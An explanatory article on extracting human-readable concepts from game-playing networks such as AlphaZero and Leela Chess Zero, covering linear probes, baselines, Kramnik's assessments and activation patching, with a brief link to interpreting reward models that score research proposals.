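# Extracting teachable concepts from superhuman game-playing networks, and whether the method could explain a model's research preferences

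## What does AlphaZero know that it cannot tell us?

AlphaZero is a program that plays chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go at a level no human can match. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, presented it in December 2017. Its designers gave it little beyond the rules of each game, with no library of openings or human games to copy, and it learned the rest by playing against itself. A year later, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues) reported a match of 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, the 2016 world champion among chess programs. AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest.

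AlphaZero is hard to learn from because it outputs only a move and some numbers. It can't explain a quiet queen move, as a coach could, by saying that the attack has stalled and the game will be decided on the other side of the board. Whatever it has learned is contained in its network's calculations, and a few researchers have tried to extract it, put it in a form people can study, and teach it to grandmasters (holders of the highest title in chess). The same difficulty arises with any AI system that scores things without giving reasons, including systems that score research proposals.

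### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero uses a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. The network takes in a position and produces two outputs, a policy and a value, so it is called a policy-value network. The policy is a probability for each possible move. The value is a forecast of the result, on a scale from −1 (a loss) through 0 (a draw) to +1 (a win). *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) writes this as (p, v) = f(s), where s is the position, p the policy and v the value.

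Training begins with random parameters, so the first games are nonsense. The same program plays both sides. When a game ends, the rules supply its result z, which is −1, 0 or +1, and the training procedure goes back over positions from the game and measures how far off the network was. The measure is a loss, a number that training tries to make small:

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the network's forecast. If the network gave +0.3 and the player won, the term is 0.7² = 0.49; after a draw it is 0.09, and after a loss 1.69. The second term compares the policy with π, which records how a search procedure (described below) divided its effort among the moves. It grows when the network gave little probability to moves the search favoured. The third term keeps the parameters, θ, from growing too large. Training then shifts the parameters slightly in the direction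 that lowers l, and the adjusted network plays the next games. For chess, Silver and colleagues repeated this step 700,000 times, on 4,096 positions at a time, over 44 million games. This took about nine hours on several thousand of Google's specialised chips.

In this loop, no one tells the network that a king is exposed or a bishop is bad. It gets only results and search statistics. It also cannot have relied on memory alone. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, puts the number of possible chess positions at around 10⁴⁷, and the network's 44 million games cover almost none of them. To play well in positions it has never seen, the network must use something it learned from the ones it has, and concept researchers are trying to find out what that is.

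### From a position to a move

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) includes a position in which White's queen and rooks are ready to attack a weakened Black king. Most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook (Rxh5), and a grandmaster who studied the position chose that move. AlphaZero instead retreats the queen to c1 to regroup on the other side of the board.

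The program has to turn such a position into numbers before the network can process it. It uses 119 grids, each eight squares by eight. Most mark where each kind of piece stands, now and in the seven preceding positions, and a few record facts that the board does not show, such as whether a side may still castle.

The numbers then pass through the network's layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers, called activations, from the previous layer's list. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) gives the rule as z(d+1) = z(d) + f(z(d)), which means that each of the roughly twenty main layers adds a correction, f(z(d)), to its input and passes on the sum. Layer 19, the last before the network splits into a policy branch and a value branch, has 16,384 activations for each position. The policy branch assigns probabilities to 4,672 conceivable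 moves, and the program sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero.

Suppose the policy gives Rxh5 a probability of 45% and Qc1 only 8% (all figures in this example are invented). A program that used the policy alone would play Rxh5, the natural move. AlphaZero instead uses both the policy and the value estimates in Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), a procedure that explores possible continuations before choosing a move. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows a sequence of moves until it reaches a position that the network has not yet evaluated. At each step, the search gives priority to moves with a high policy probability, a good average value so far, and few earlier visits. The network then evaluates the new position, and the result is included in the average value of every move that led there.

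Most of the early simulations try Rxh5, but a few moves later the attack fails to break through and they return values near 0. The few that try Qc1 return values near +0.3, so the search shifts toward that move. After 800 simulations, the number AlphaZero used per move in training, Qc1 has 600 visits, Rxh5 has 150 and all other moves together have 50. In a match, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits. In training, the shares of visits (75%, 19% and 6%) become π in the loss formula, so the next time a similar position comes up, the network will give Qc1 more than 8% before any search begins.

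The 2018 paper by Silver and colleagues traces the same process in a real game against Stockfish, where AlphaZero's search considers advancing one pawn and eventually settles on another.

### A verdict without a reason

A value of +0.3 is a forecast of the average result. Thirty wins and seventy draws in a hundred games would produce it, and so would sixty-five wins and thirty-five losses. The value therefore doesn't distinguish a small, safe edge from a position that either side could win, much less show whether White's advantage comes from a safer king, an extra pawn or a knight that Black can never dislodge.

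The earlier preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), illustrates the loss of information with a queen ending in which AlphaZero, playing Black, pushes a pawn to g4 and forces a draw. The grandmaster who reviewed the move thought it the worst practical choice on the board, because other moves also held the draw at no risk while leaving White plenty of chances to go wrong. AlphaZero's training gave it no incentive to prefer those moves, since a draw is worth 0 whether any opponent could find it or it demands a string of exact moves.

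The version of Stockfish that AlphaZero beat scored a position by adding up weighted features that programmers had written by hand, such as material, mobility, pawn structure and king safety. One could print how much each feature contributed to the score. That list did not fully explain a move, because the score was reliable only in quiet positions and Stockfish chose its move by searching through millions of positions. But each feature had a name, unlike the 16,384 numbers at AlphaZero's layer 19.

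AlphaZero can show its calculations. A rollout is one sequence of future moves and positions from the search tree. The published rollout for the queen retreat is eight moves deep and ends with White better. A strong player can learn a good deal from that, but the rollout doesn't show which feature of the position called for the plan, or therefore when to try the same plan again. *Inside the (deep) mind of AlphaZero*, by the chess writer Albert Silver (2018), quotes an editorial in which the former world champion Garry Kasparov welcomed AlphaZero's play as something people could learn from but added that "explainability is still an issue".

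The same problem arises when a model scores research proposals instead of chess positions. A reward model learns to score outputs, usually from judgments of which of two outputs is better. A research-value model is a reward model that scores research ideas or experiments by how valuable it predicts they will turn out to be. Such a model might give 0.7 to a proposed experiment and 0.4 to its rival, and an AI system might propose to use a month of computing time on the first. The overseer, the person responsible for approving, redirecting or stopping the work an AI system proposes, has only the two proposals and their scores. The 0.7 might reflect a flaw in the rival design that every human reviewer missed, or it might reflect fashionable vocabulary. Without some access to what the score depends on, the overseer cannot tell which, and so cannot tell whether approving the experiment is sensible.

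### What people know and what machines know

Schut and colleagues frame the problem with two overlapping circles, H for what humans know and M for what a machine knows. The overlap, M∩H, is what both know, H−M is what only humans know, and M−H is what only the machine knows. They argue that most attempts to explain neural networks try to describe all of M in terms that belong to the overlap, so anything outside it is either missed or mistaken for something familiar. They target M−H instead. "Know" is a loose word for a network, and they acknowledge in the preprint that they use "knowledge" interchangeably with "representational space", the range of things a system's internal numbers can express.

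Their standard example of M−H comes from Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, played a match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone where professionals would not have considered playing. Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that commentators at first took the move for a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. Google put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000.

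Move 37 is weaker evidence of knowledge that only a machine had than its fame suggests. Unlike AlphaZero, AlphaGo first learned from thousands of expert human games, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page. The 1 in 10,000 figure measures how rare the move was, and a rare move can still combine familiar ideas. Move 37 was a shoulder hit, a shape every serious Go player learns, played one line higher than usual. The move does seem to have been good. According to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo, a later Go program, would also have played it after first exchanging one pair of moves.

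Surprise alone does not show where a superhuman move comes from. Schut and colleagues list three possible sources: computing power, new ways of reasoning with ideas people already have, and knowledge people do not have at all. They set the first aside and call the other two together "superhuman knowledge". This label is generous, which matters for everything built on it, because it counts an unfamiliar use of a familiar idea as a member of M−H. Their queen retreat is probably an example of such a use. Any club player understands moving pieces to the other wing, but the grandmaster did not see that this was the moment to do it.

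Some of AlphaZero's moves may also be impossible to teach because they are good only for a player who can calculate as much as it does. Its advantage over other programs must lie largely in better judgement of each position, since it examined about 60,000 positions a second against Stockfish's 60 million and still won when it had only a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. But Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) estimate in *AlphaZero* that it looks at tens of thousands of moves per decision, while a grandmaster looks at hundreds.

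### A concept as a direction

Searching the network for members of M−H requires some idea of what they would look like there. Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge that contains only information useful for solving a task. For example, someone who understands the concept of a beak can use it to identify birds. The researchers assume that each concept corresponds to a direction in a layer's activation space, and they call this direction a concept vector.

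For example, suppose a layer has only two activations, and the vector for the concept "White has more space" is (2, 1). A position's score is twice its first activation plus its second. Three positions with activations (3, 1), (1, 2) and (0, 3) score 7, 4 and 3, so the first has most of the concept and the third has least. The concept is a weighted combination of both activations, and the second alone would rank the positions in reverse. A position scores higher as its activations move in the direction of the vector. At layer 19 the arithmetic is the same, with 16,384 activations instead of two.

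Some concepts cannot be represented by a direction. If a concept were present at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) but absent at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), its rule would be "both numbers have the same sign", and no choice of weights could score the first pair above the second. A search for directions would miss it. Schut and colleagues call their linearity assumption strong and accept that they may overlook such concepts. They defend it on the grounds that it has worked surprisingly often in other networks. Evidence from AlphaZero also supports it, since McGrath and colleagues found that weighted sums of its activations recover many human chess concepts, at least in part.

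## Do human chess concepts appear in a network that never saw a human game?

Researchers had found human concepts in other neural networks before anyone looked for them in AlphaZero. Some units in image classifiers respond to snow or mountain tops, and the activations of some language models reflect the grammar of a sentence. But those networks learned from photographs, labels and sentences that people produced, so they may have picked up the concepts from that data. AlphaZero is a cleaner test because it learned only from its own games.

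McGrath and colleagues ran that test. Their team included Vladimir Kramnik, world chess champion from 2000 to 2007, and published the final version of the study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2022. In a longer preprint, they explain that they began with familiar concepts because, if AlphaZero's activations had been unrelated to them, studying the network more closely would probably have been a waste of effort.

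### Turning chess terms into numbers

To search a network for a concept such as "king safety", researchers must first turn it into something measurable. McGrath and colleagues define a concept as a function that takes a position and returns a number. For instance, the concept "bishop pair" returns 1 if the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise.

The researchers took 93 of their concepts from the hand-written evaluation function of Stockfish 8, which includes terms for threats, passed pawns and space, with separate versions for each side and each phase of the game. They wrote another 116 functions, most of them narrower. One checks whether a knight attacks two more valuable pieces at once, another checks whether the opponent threatens mate in one, and a third counts the pawns with no friendly pawn on a neighbouring file.

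McGrath and colleagues chose Stockfish 8, although it was already out of date, because they wanted to refer to observations in *Game Changer*, a 2019 book by Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan that compared AlphaZero's style with that version's. Stockfish's developers also made a neural network its main evaluation in 2020, and a network has no named terms to use as concepts. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reuses the same set of concepts on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's approach. It argues that the old engine's weaker play doesn't matter, since its terms serve only as readable descriptions of a position. Those descriptions still come from one group of programmers, and McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that Stockfish's formula for king safety differs from a grandmaster's idea of it.

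The researchers drew 100,000 human games at random from the ChessBase archive, removed repeated positions, and sampled 100,000 positions for training, 30,000 for tuning and 30,000 for testing. For yes-or-no concepts, they balanced the sample so that half the positions had the property, which left as few as 50,363 training positions for the rarest concept. They only recorded AlphaZero's activations on these positions and did not train it on them. Using the same positions throughout let them compare early and late versions of the network fairly, though human games may not contain the kinds of position that AlphaZero reaches when it plays itself.

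### How the probe works

The earlier example of a concept vector, (2, 1), took the weights as known. A linear probe is a way of finding them. For each concept c and each layer d, McGrath and colleagues looked for the weights w that make this sum as small as possible:

L(g(z(d)), c) + λ‖w‖₁

Here z(d) is the layer's list of activations, and g(z(d)) = w·z(d) + b is the probe's prediction, where b is a constant. L is the squared difference between the prediction and the true value of the concept, averaged over the training positions. The last term is the sum of the weights' absolute values, multiplied by a small penalty, λ.

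Suppose a position has activations (3, 1) and the probe has weights (2, 1), with b = 0. The probe's output is 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7. If Stockfish scores the position's space at 7.5, the squared error is 0.25. With λ = 0.01, the penalty is 0.01 × (2 + 1) = 0.03, so the error plus the penalty is 0.28. For a yes-or-no concept, the probe maps its output to a value between 0 and 1, which is interpreted as a probability.

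The penalty makes the probe sparse. A weight goes to zero unless it reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty, so the probe ignores most of the layer's 16,384 activations. The researchers kept the probe this simple because a more powerful one might learn to compute king safety from the positions of the pieces, and its success then wouldn't be evidence that AlphaZero represents king safety.

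A sparse probe can also be too simple to detect a concept that the network represents, so a low score doesn't prove that the concept is missing. For example, a network might have 64 activations, one per square, each of which is large when the opponent's queen can be captured on that square. A sparse probe may keep weights only for the squares where queens are most often captured, and miss captures on the rest.

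The score for a numerical concept is r², the share of the variation between positions that the probe predicts. If three test positions have true values of 1, 2 and 3, always guessing the average gives squared errors totalling 2. A probe that guesses 1.2, 2 and 2.6 has squared errors totalling 0.2, so r² = 1 − 0.2/2 = 0.9. For yes-or-no concepts, the researchers rescaled accuracy so that random guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1, so a probe that is right 90% of the time scores 0.8.

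### Baselines and what-when-where plots

A high probe score on its own is weak evidence that AlphaZero has learned a concept. The piece count, for example, can be computed directly from the raw input, so a probe will find it in almost any layer, whether or not AlphaZero has learned anything. McGrath and colleagues used three baselines to account for this.

In the first check, the researchers trained probes on the raw input. In the second, they trained probes on the network before training, when its parameters were still random. Even a random network turns the 7,616 numbers of the input into 16,384 mixtures of them, which might make a concept easier to predict by luck. In the third, they trained probes to predict random numbers. Those probes scored zero everywhere, so the method was not finding patterns in noise.

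They then repeated the probing for every layer and for many saved versions of the network, from the first training step to the millionth. This gave a grid of scores for each concept (what), with training steps along one axis (when) and layers along the other (where), which they call a what-when-where plot. The first two baselines are two edges of the grid, the raw input at layer 0 and the untrained network at step 0. If scores are low along both edges and high in the middle, AlphaZero learned to compute something closely related to the concept. If scores are high along the input edge, the concept was already easy to read from the raw input.

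A rising probe score means that the network has put information into a form that a simple weighted sum can use. The layers rearrange information rather than add it, because everything the network can work out about a position is already in its input. Similarly, a photograph with its pixels scrambled in a known order contains as much information as the original, but it's much harder to recognise a face in it.

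### What the probes found

For most concepts, probe scores stayed low until about 32,000 training steps and then rose quickly. In the trained network, they climbed from layer to layer until about layer 10, halfway through, and then mostly levelled off. By 64,000 steps, a probe at layer 10 could predict Stockfish's total score for a position with an r² above 0.75. McGrath and colleagues repeated the analysis on a second AlphaZero, trained from different random parameters, and got closely matching plots.

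Part of the gradual climb comes from the network's architecture. Each layer combines information only from nearby squares, so it takes several layers to follow a bishop's diagonal across the board. Short-range captures therefore become readable in earlier layers than long-range ones.

Whether the opponent could give mate in one move if it were their turn kept getting easier to detect through the later layers. To represent this, the network must take some account of the opponent's possible moves. AlphaZero's network therefore seems to compute at least one move ahead before the tree search begins.

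The researchers picked out the positions where the probe's predicted Stockfish score was furthest from the real one. In all 12 positions where the prediction was too favourable to White, White could take Black's queen, often in the middle of an exchange. Stockfish's formula doesn't need to cover this, since its search continues until the exchange is over. AlphaZero's search may stop partway through an exchange, so its network has to judge such positions directly. This was the first combination of concept, layer and training step that the researchers tried, so they didn't select it for its results.

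Probes predicted Stockfish's "threats" score, however, better at first and then worse as AlphaZero became stronger. In well-trained networks, they predicted threats, material and imbalance (a term that compares combinations of pieces, such as two bishops against a bishop and a knight) best in early layers and much worse in later ones. These declines could mean that AlphaZero outgrew these human ideas. For material, that fits *Game Changer*, in which Sadler and Regan found that AlphaZero weighs it differently from Stockfish. But the network might also use the information early and then discard it, or keep it in a form that a weighted sum can't read.

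Pálsson and Björnsson's *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* demonstrates the last possibility with a small network that compresses a chess position into 32 numbers and then reconstructs the position from them. As training went on, a linear probe became worse at telling from the 32 numbers whether White still had a queen. Yet the network was reconstructing positions almost perfectly, so the numbers must still have encoded that information. A probe's falling score on threats therefore can't show by itself that AlphaZero stopped representing threats, particularly as narrower concepts such as "can capture the queen" stayed easy to detect.

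A few concepts could hardly be read at all. Many of these concern pawns, such as the number of pawns on the same colour of square as a player's only bishop. The sparsity penalty may be a cause here too, since there are more pawns than any other type of piece and a probe needs more weights to track them.

It would have been more surprising to find no overlap between human chess concepts and AlphaZero's than to find some. AlphaZero had no reason to imitate people, but its training rewarded winning, and people have for centuries kept the concepts that help to win games. The study is good evidence that human and machine knowledge overlap in chess, where people and AlphaZero both had plenty of clear feedback. It's much weaker evidence that they would overlap in a field where people's concepts have been tested less.

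### From concepts to the value output

A readable concept may have nothing to do with AlphaZero's judgement of a position. For a first look at the connection, McGrath and colleagues ran a second regression in the opposite direction. They started from the human concepts and tried to predict the network's value output, v, with this formula:

v̂ = tanh(w·c + b)

Here c is a list of concept scores and w is a list of their weights. The function tanh maps any number to the range from −1 to +1, which is also the range of v. The weights show how much each concept helps to predict AlphaZero's evaluation.

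They first used only the differences between the two sides in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. Dividing each piece's weight by the pawn's weight gives its value in pawns. The standard values in chess books are three for a knight or bishop, five for a rook and nine for a queen. AlphaZero's implied values approached these by about 128,000 training steps, although no one had given it the standard values.

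They then used six of Stockfish's broader terms. Material and space helped first, with weights distinguishable from zero after 2,000 steps. King safety, mobility and threats followed after 8,000 steps but became important only from about 32,000, when the probes also began to detect them. Imbalance hardly ever mattered. Doggers reports in *How AlphaZero Learns Chess*, on Chess.com, that the weight on material fell somewhat late in training as the subtler concepts became more important.

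Human beginners also learn to count pieces before they learn to judge an attack. But the regression shows only which human concepts correlate with AlphaZero's evaluation, v. It doesn't show whether AlphaZero computes v from anything like those concepts, and it can't assign weight to a feature that isn't on the list, however important that feature is.

### Two histories of chess

Nenad Tomašev, one of the study's authors, told Doggers that he wanted to know whether chess theory has a natural order of development. Researchers can investigate this by retraining AlphaZero as often as they like, since they can't rerun the last five centuries of human chess.

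The researchers compared how opening moves changed during AlphaZero's training and over human history, using entropy, a measure of how widely choices are spread. White has 20 possible first moves, so the entropy is log₂ 20 = 4.32 bits if all are equally likely and 0 if everyone plays the same one. AlphaZero began at 4.32 bits and had narrowed to 2.86 after a million steps, averaged over three training runs, which is as varied as an even choice among about seven moves. Human play became more varied over time. In games recorded between 1400 and 1800, the entropy was 0.33 bits, because almost everyone advanced the king's pawn two squares (1.e4). By the end of the twentieth century, top players had reached 1.87 bits, equivalent to an even choice among nearly four moves.

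This contrast is less informative than it looks. AlphaZero's history begins with random moves, while the human record leaves out beginners and starts with people who already had firm ideas about openings. The human record is also sparse at first, with only 135 games for those four centuries. AlphaZero's training adds random noise to the move probabilities to encourage exploration, which keeps some weight on every move, so the final gap doesn't show that AlphaZero favors a wider range of openings than grandmasters do.

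For the first 25,000 training steps, AlphaZero had almost no preferences among opening moves. Then, within a few tens of thousands of steps, it adopted the openings that people consider sound. The total probability it gave to Black's four most popular replies to 1.e4 rose from 20% to 80%. A random choice among the 20 possible moves would give them 20%. The probe scores jumped at about the same time. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network first needed concepts such as material and mobility to recognise a good opening. The order of events fits, but they did not test whether one caused the other.

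Different training runs did not always settle on the same openings. The Ruy Lopez, one of the oldest, begins 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5. Black's main replies are 3...a6, which attacks the bishop with a pawn, and 3...Nf6, the Berlin Defence. Players long thought the Berlin slightly inferior, until Kramnik used it successfully in his 2000 title match against Kasparov. Many experts now consider the two moves equally good. Four AlphaZero networks, trained in the same way from different random parameters, gave them these probabilities before any search:

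| Training run | 3...a6 | 3...Nf6 (Berlin) | 3...Bc5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 89.2% | 5.5% | 0.7% |
| Run 2 | 2.0% | 92.8% | 0.8% |
| Run 3 | 4.6% | 88.9% | 1.3% |
| Run 4 | 85.8% | 7.7% | 1.3% |

Two runs strongly preferred one move and two strongly preferred the other. If the moves are about equally good, either choice is fine, but the difference between them doesn't justify such a strong preference. Training probably exaggerates small differences, because the search explores a move more when its probability is slightly higher, which raises that probability again in the next round of training.

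The second network's 92.8% preference for the Berlin may be an accident of training, but someone who studied only that network might look for an insight behind it. The concept plots, by contrast, were much the same in both runs the researchers probed. Two networks can apparently share most of their readable concepts and still make opposite choices, so it makes sense to check a preference across several training runs before trying to explain it.

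### Kramnik's assessment

For the study, Kramnik read games between versions of AlphaZero saved after 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 training steps. The researchers gave him 100 games from each pair of consecutive versions. Before he saw any of the measurements, he wrote down what he thought the stronger side had learned.

The version from 32,000 steps won all 100 games against the one from 16,000. Kramnik thought that the weaker version had only a crude idea of what pieces were worth and lost material in exchanges, while its successor had a solid grasp of it. The 64,000-step version then beat the 32,000-step version 79 times, with 20 draws and one loss. Here he saw the main difference in king safety, since the weaker side underestimated attacks against its king and overestimated its own. The 128,000-step version was better still at telling which attacks would succeed. It sometimes accepted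 a sacrifice, defended, and won with the extra material. (The published result of this last pairing, 52 wins, 20 draws and 8 losses, adds up to only 80 games.)

Kramnik's impressions agree well with the value regression, in which material also came first and king safety later. They are useful support because they are based on whole games instead of activations. But they are one expert's opinion, and Kramnik co-authored the study, so the agreement is a consistency check rather than an independent replication.

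Kramnik also thought that AlphaZero had learned tactics, meaning short forcing sequences, before it learned slower positional play. McGrath and colleagues tested this by having each pair of versions play 1,000 games from tactical openings and 1,000 from quiet ones. The version at 64,000 training steps outperformed the one at 32,000 by 365 Elo rating points in the tactical games and 343 in the quiet ones. The version at 128,000 steps outperformed the one at 64,000 by 152 points in the tactical games and 123 in the quiet ones. Both differences between tactical and quiet games are in the direction Kramnik predicted, but they are small, and the researchers call the evidence circumstantial.

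### What the human concepts left out

Probes can detect only the concepts researchers think to test for, so McGrath and colleagues also used non-negative matrix factorisation, a method that breaks a large table of numbers into a few recurring patterns without anyone specifying in advance what they should mean. Each layer of AlphaZero holds 256 activations for each square of the board. The method approximated each set of 256 as a sum of 36 patterns, or factors, which the researchers could draw as shaded maps on a chessboard. Across 20 layers, this gave them 720 factors to examine.

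Some factors were easy to interpret. One showed the diagonal moves available to the player, over short distances in the first layer and longer distances in later layers. Another, in layer 3, seemed to count how many enemy pieces could move to each square. But most factors in later layers remained unexplained. The researchers may have chosen the wrong number of factors, the later layers may not match the squares of the board as closely, or the factors may represent something too complicated to recognise from a map.

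This fits with the levelling-off at layer 10. If nearly all the human concepts are in place halfway through the network, the second half must be doing something else, perhaps choosing moves or computing features that weren't on the list. Kramnik told Doggers that AlphaZero seemed to find some patterns meaningful that "make little sense for humans", and he suspected that people were missing something important. The factors neither confirm nor refute his suspicion. Testing it would require a method for extracting concepts that have no name yet.

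### Go, Stockfish's network and Hex

Similar studies of other games and programs make it less likely that these results are peculiar to AlphaZero's chess. In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) took their concepts from volunteer reviewers' comments on about 10,000 Go games. They trained linear probes to predict from a network's activations whether the comment on a position would contain a particular Go term. They tested one network that had learned to imitate games and another, ELF OpenGo, that had learned by reinforcement, as AlphaGo Zero did.

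They scored each probe by how often it ranked a position whose comment used the term above one whose comment did not, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. "Pincer", an attack on a stone near the corner, scored 0.91 in both networks. "Ko", a repeating capture, scored 0.80 in the imitator and 0.86 in ELF OpenGo. Vague words such as "up" scored below 0.6, and all the Go terms together averaged about 0.7. Comments are poor labels because reviewers often don't mention what both players can see. Patterns that a program could identify on the board, such as walls and ladders, averaged 0.96 in one network and 0.98 in the other.

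The two networks' scores were almost perfectly correlated across words (0.97). This suggests that learning by imitation isn't what makes a network's activations readable in human terms. However, some of the agreement must come from the words themselves, since a word that reviewers use loosely will be hard to predict from any network.

The case of Stockfish is a good test of the human formulas, because for a time the program offered both its old hand-written evaluation and its new neural network. Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, compared the two on 100,000 positions. The network's implied piece values were close to the textbook ones, as AlphaZero's had been. But they report that a weighted sum of the old terms explained less than half of the variation in the network's scores. (The contributions they list for the separate terms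 add up to about three quarters, so the exact share is unclear.)

King safety was the most revealing term. Its old formula contributed less than a quarter as much to explaining the network's scores as it did to explaining the hand-written ones. But in the positions the researchers examined where the two evaluations favoured opposite sides, the network usually assessed attacks more realistically, while the formula overrated a rook or queen that could attack the king immediately. The network seems to have a better version of king safety than the human formula. A probe for the human version would give the network a low score, which could be misread as evidence that it lacks the concept.

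Stockfish's network also recognised forks and mating attacks without any search. McGrath and colleagues had linked AlphaZero's ability to look ahead to its training on search results, which teaches it to predict moves. Stockfish's network only scores positions, so a network evidently doesn't need to learn move prediction to spot threats.

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) found a similar pattern in a newer program, a chess transformer, which is the type of network used in language models. Its early layers matched human concepts with up to 85% accuracy, but deeper layers matched them less closely. Accuracy also dropped in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting squares and so makes memorised openings useless. The paper interprets this as a sign that the network's grasp of the concepts is shallow.

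The study of Hex went furthest in connecting concepts with play. In Hex, two players take turns filling cells, and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) probed an AlphaZero-style program for nine patterns that Hex players teach one another. The simplest is the bridge, two stones with two empty cells between them. If the opponent takes one of the cells, the player can connect the stones by taking the other.

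The researchers generated 2,500 boards for each concept and used a stricter baseline than a random network. They rearranged the cells of every board by the same rule, which kept all the information but destroyed the shapes that matter in Hex. Only the accuracy that a probe gained on real boards over shuffled ones counted as evidence for a concept. The program passed this test for most concepts. Patterns that could win the game at once were clearest in the last layers, while those that would pay off only later were clearest in the middle layers.

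Lovering and colleagues also tested whether the program could play the patterns, a first step towards finding out whether a network uses the concepts that probes find in it. They built boards on which the right reply wins and any other reply loses. During training, the program began to improve at these tests before the probes began to improve at finding the concepts. This is probably because the tree search finds a pattern first, and the network learns it later by learning to predict the search's choices.

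By the end of training, the program could use all the connecting patterns to win. It did worse with dead cells, which can't affect the result whoever fills them. Human players learn to leave these cells alone, but the fully trained program still wasted moves on them in a quarter of the tests. Training did little to discourage this, because a wasted move doesn't change the result when the game is already decided.

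## Does finding a concept show that the network uses it?

A successful probe shows only that a layer contains the information. The Hex program could play most of the patterns that probes had found in it, which is some evidence that it uses that information, but a program can play a pattern without relying on what the probe detected.

Suppose a layer has two activations. One measures how exposed Black's king is, and the other counts the pieces left on the board. The rest of the network multiplies the first by 0.1 and the second by 0, then adds the results to get the position's value. With an exposure of 5 and 24 pieces, the value is +0.5. A probe with weights (0, 1) recovers the piece count perfectly (r² = 1), but the network uses only the exposure to compute the value. Changing the second activation from 24 to 10 leaves the value at +0.5, whereas lowering the first from 5 to 1 reduces it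 to +0.1.

A real network could easily carry numbers like this that it doesn't use. AlphaZero's layers add to their input instead of replacing it, so information about the board can pass through many layers without affecting anything. A probe can also succeed by detecting something correlated with the concept. Castled kings tend to be less exposed, so a probe for "Black has castled" would do fairly well using only the number for king exposure, even if no part of the network represents castling.

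Researchers can test whether a network uses a concept by changing its activations and seeing whether the output changes. They can set an activation to zero (ablation), add a concept vector to it (steering), or replace it with its value from another position (patching). Each test needs a control, because activations that never occur in normal play may disrupt the network and change its move for reasons unrelated to the concept.

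### Patching one position

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) used patching to test whether Leela Chess Zero's network works out future moves. They studied the policy alone, with the tree search switched off. This version of Leela is a 15-layer transformer with a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares.

In one of their puzzles, White wins by moving a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then gives mate by moving a rook to h4. The procedure goes as follows:

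1. Run the network on the puzzle and note the probability of the knight move.
2. Make a "corrupted" copy of the position with one small change, here on h6. The change must sharply lower Leela's probability for the knight move while hardly affecting a weaker network, so that it targets something only the stronger one picks up.
3. Run the network on the corrupted copy and save its activations.
4. Run the original puzzle again, but at one layer overwrite the activations of one square, say h4, with the saved ones.
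5. Let the remaining layers finish, and compare the new probability of the knight move with the first.
6. Repeat for every square and layer.

If the probability falls, the overwritten activations held information the network needed. In this puzzle, the early layers were most sensitive at h6, where the two positions differ. The middle layers were most sensitive at h4, where the rook will land two moves later, and the late layers at g6, where the knight is about to move.

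The same pattern held on average over 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version did not. Jenner and colleagues measured the effect in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct move. At layer 10, overwriting the square of White's second move lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Overwriting the most influential of the 61 unrelated squares in each puzzle lowered them by an average of 0.55, which would reduce 50% to 37%.

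They also traced how information moves between squares. A transformer does this through attention heads, which set how much each square receives from every other. In one head in layer 12, the researchers zeroed the single entry that links the square of White's second move to the square of the first. This lowered the log odds of the right move by over 1.5 in more than a tenth of the puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 entries together had a much smaller effect. A probe also predicted White's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a network with random parameters.

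The interventions provide strong evidence that Leela uses the future move, at least in these puzzles. The probe result alone would have left that question open. However, the researchers selected puzzles likely to require look-ahead, and in 83% of them Black's reply landed on the same square as White's first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. The study shows that Leela sometimes uses a future move to choose its current one, but not how often it does so in ordinary play.

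### Used, but overruled

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied how far ahead the same network looks. Counting moves by both sides, the fifth move usually affected Leela's choice, while the seventh had a small effect and was apparently near the limit of its look-ahead. Cruz also found about 600 puzzles in which Leela was split between two first moves. Corrupting the follow-up to one of them often shifted Leela towards the other, which is what we would expect if the network compares lines of play.

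By contrast, overwriting the squares of the opponent's replies had little effect on Leela's move, even though probes could read those replies accurately. Leela may encode this information without using it. Alternatively, patching may have missed the effect, because it changes one square at a time and can miss information that the network spreads over several. Jenner and colleagues, who saw the same result, suggest that the reply in these puzzles is often too obvious to matter.

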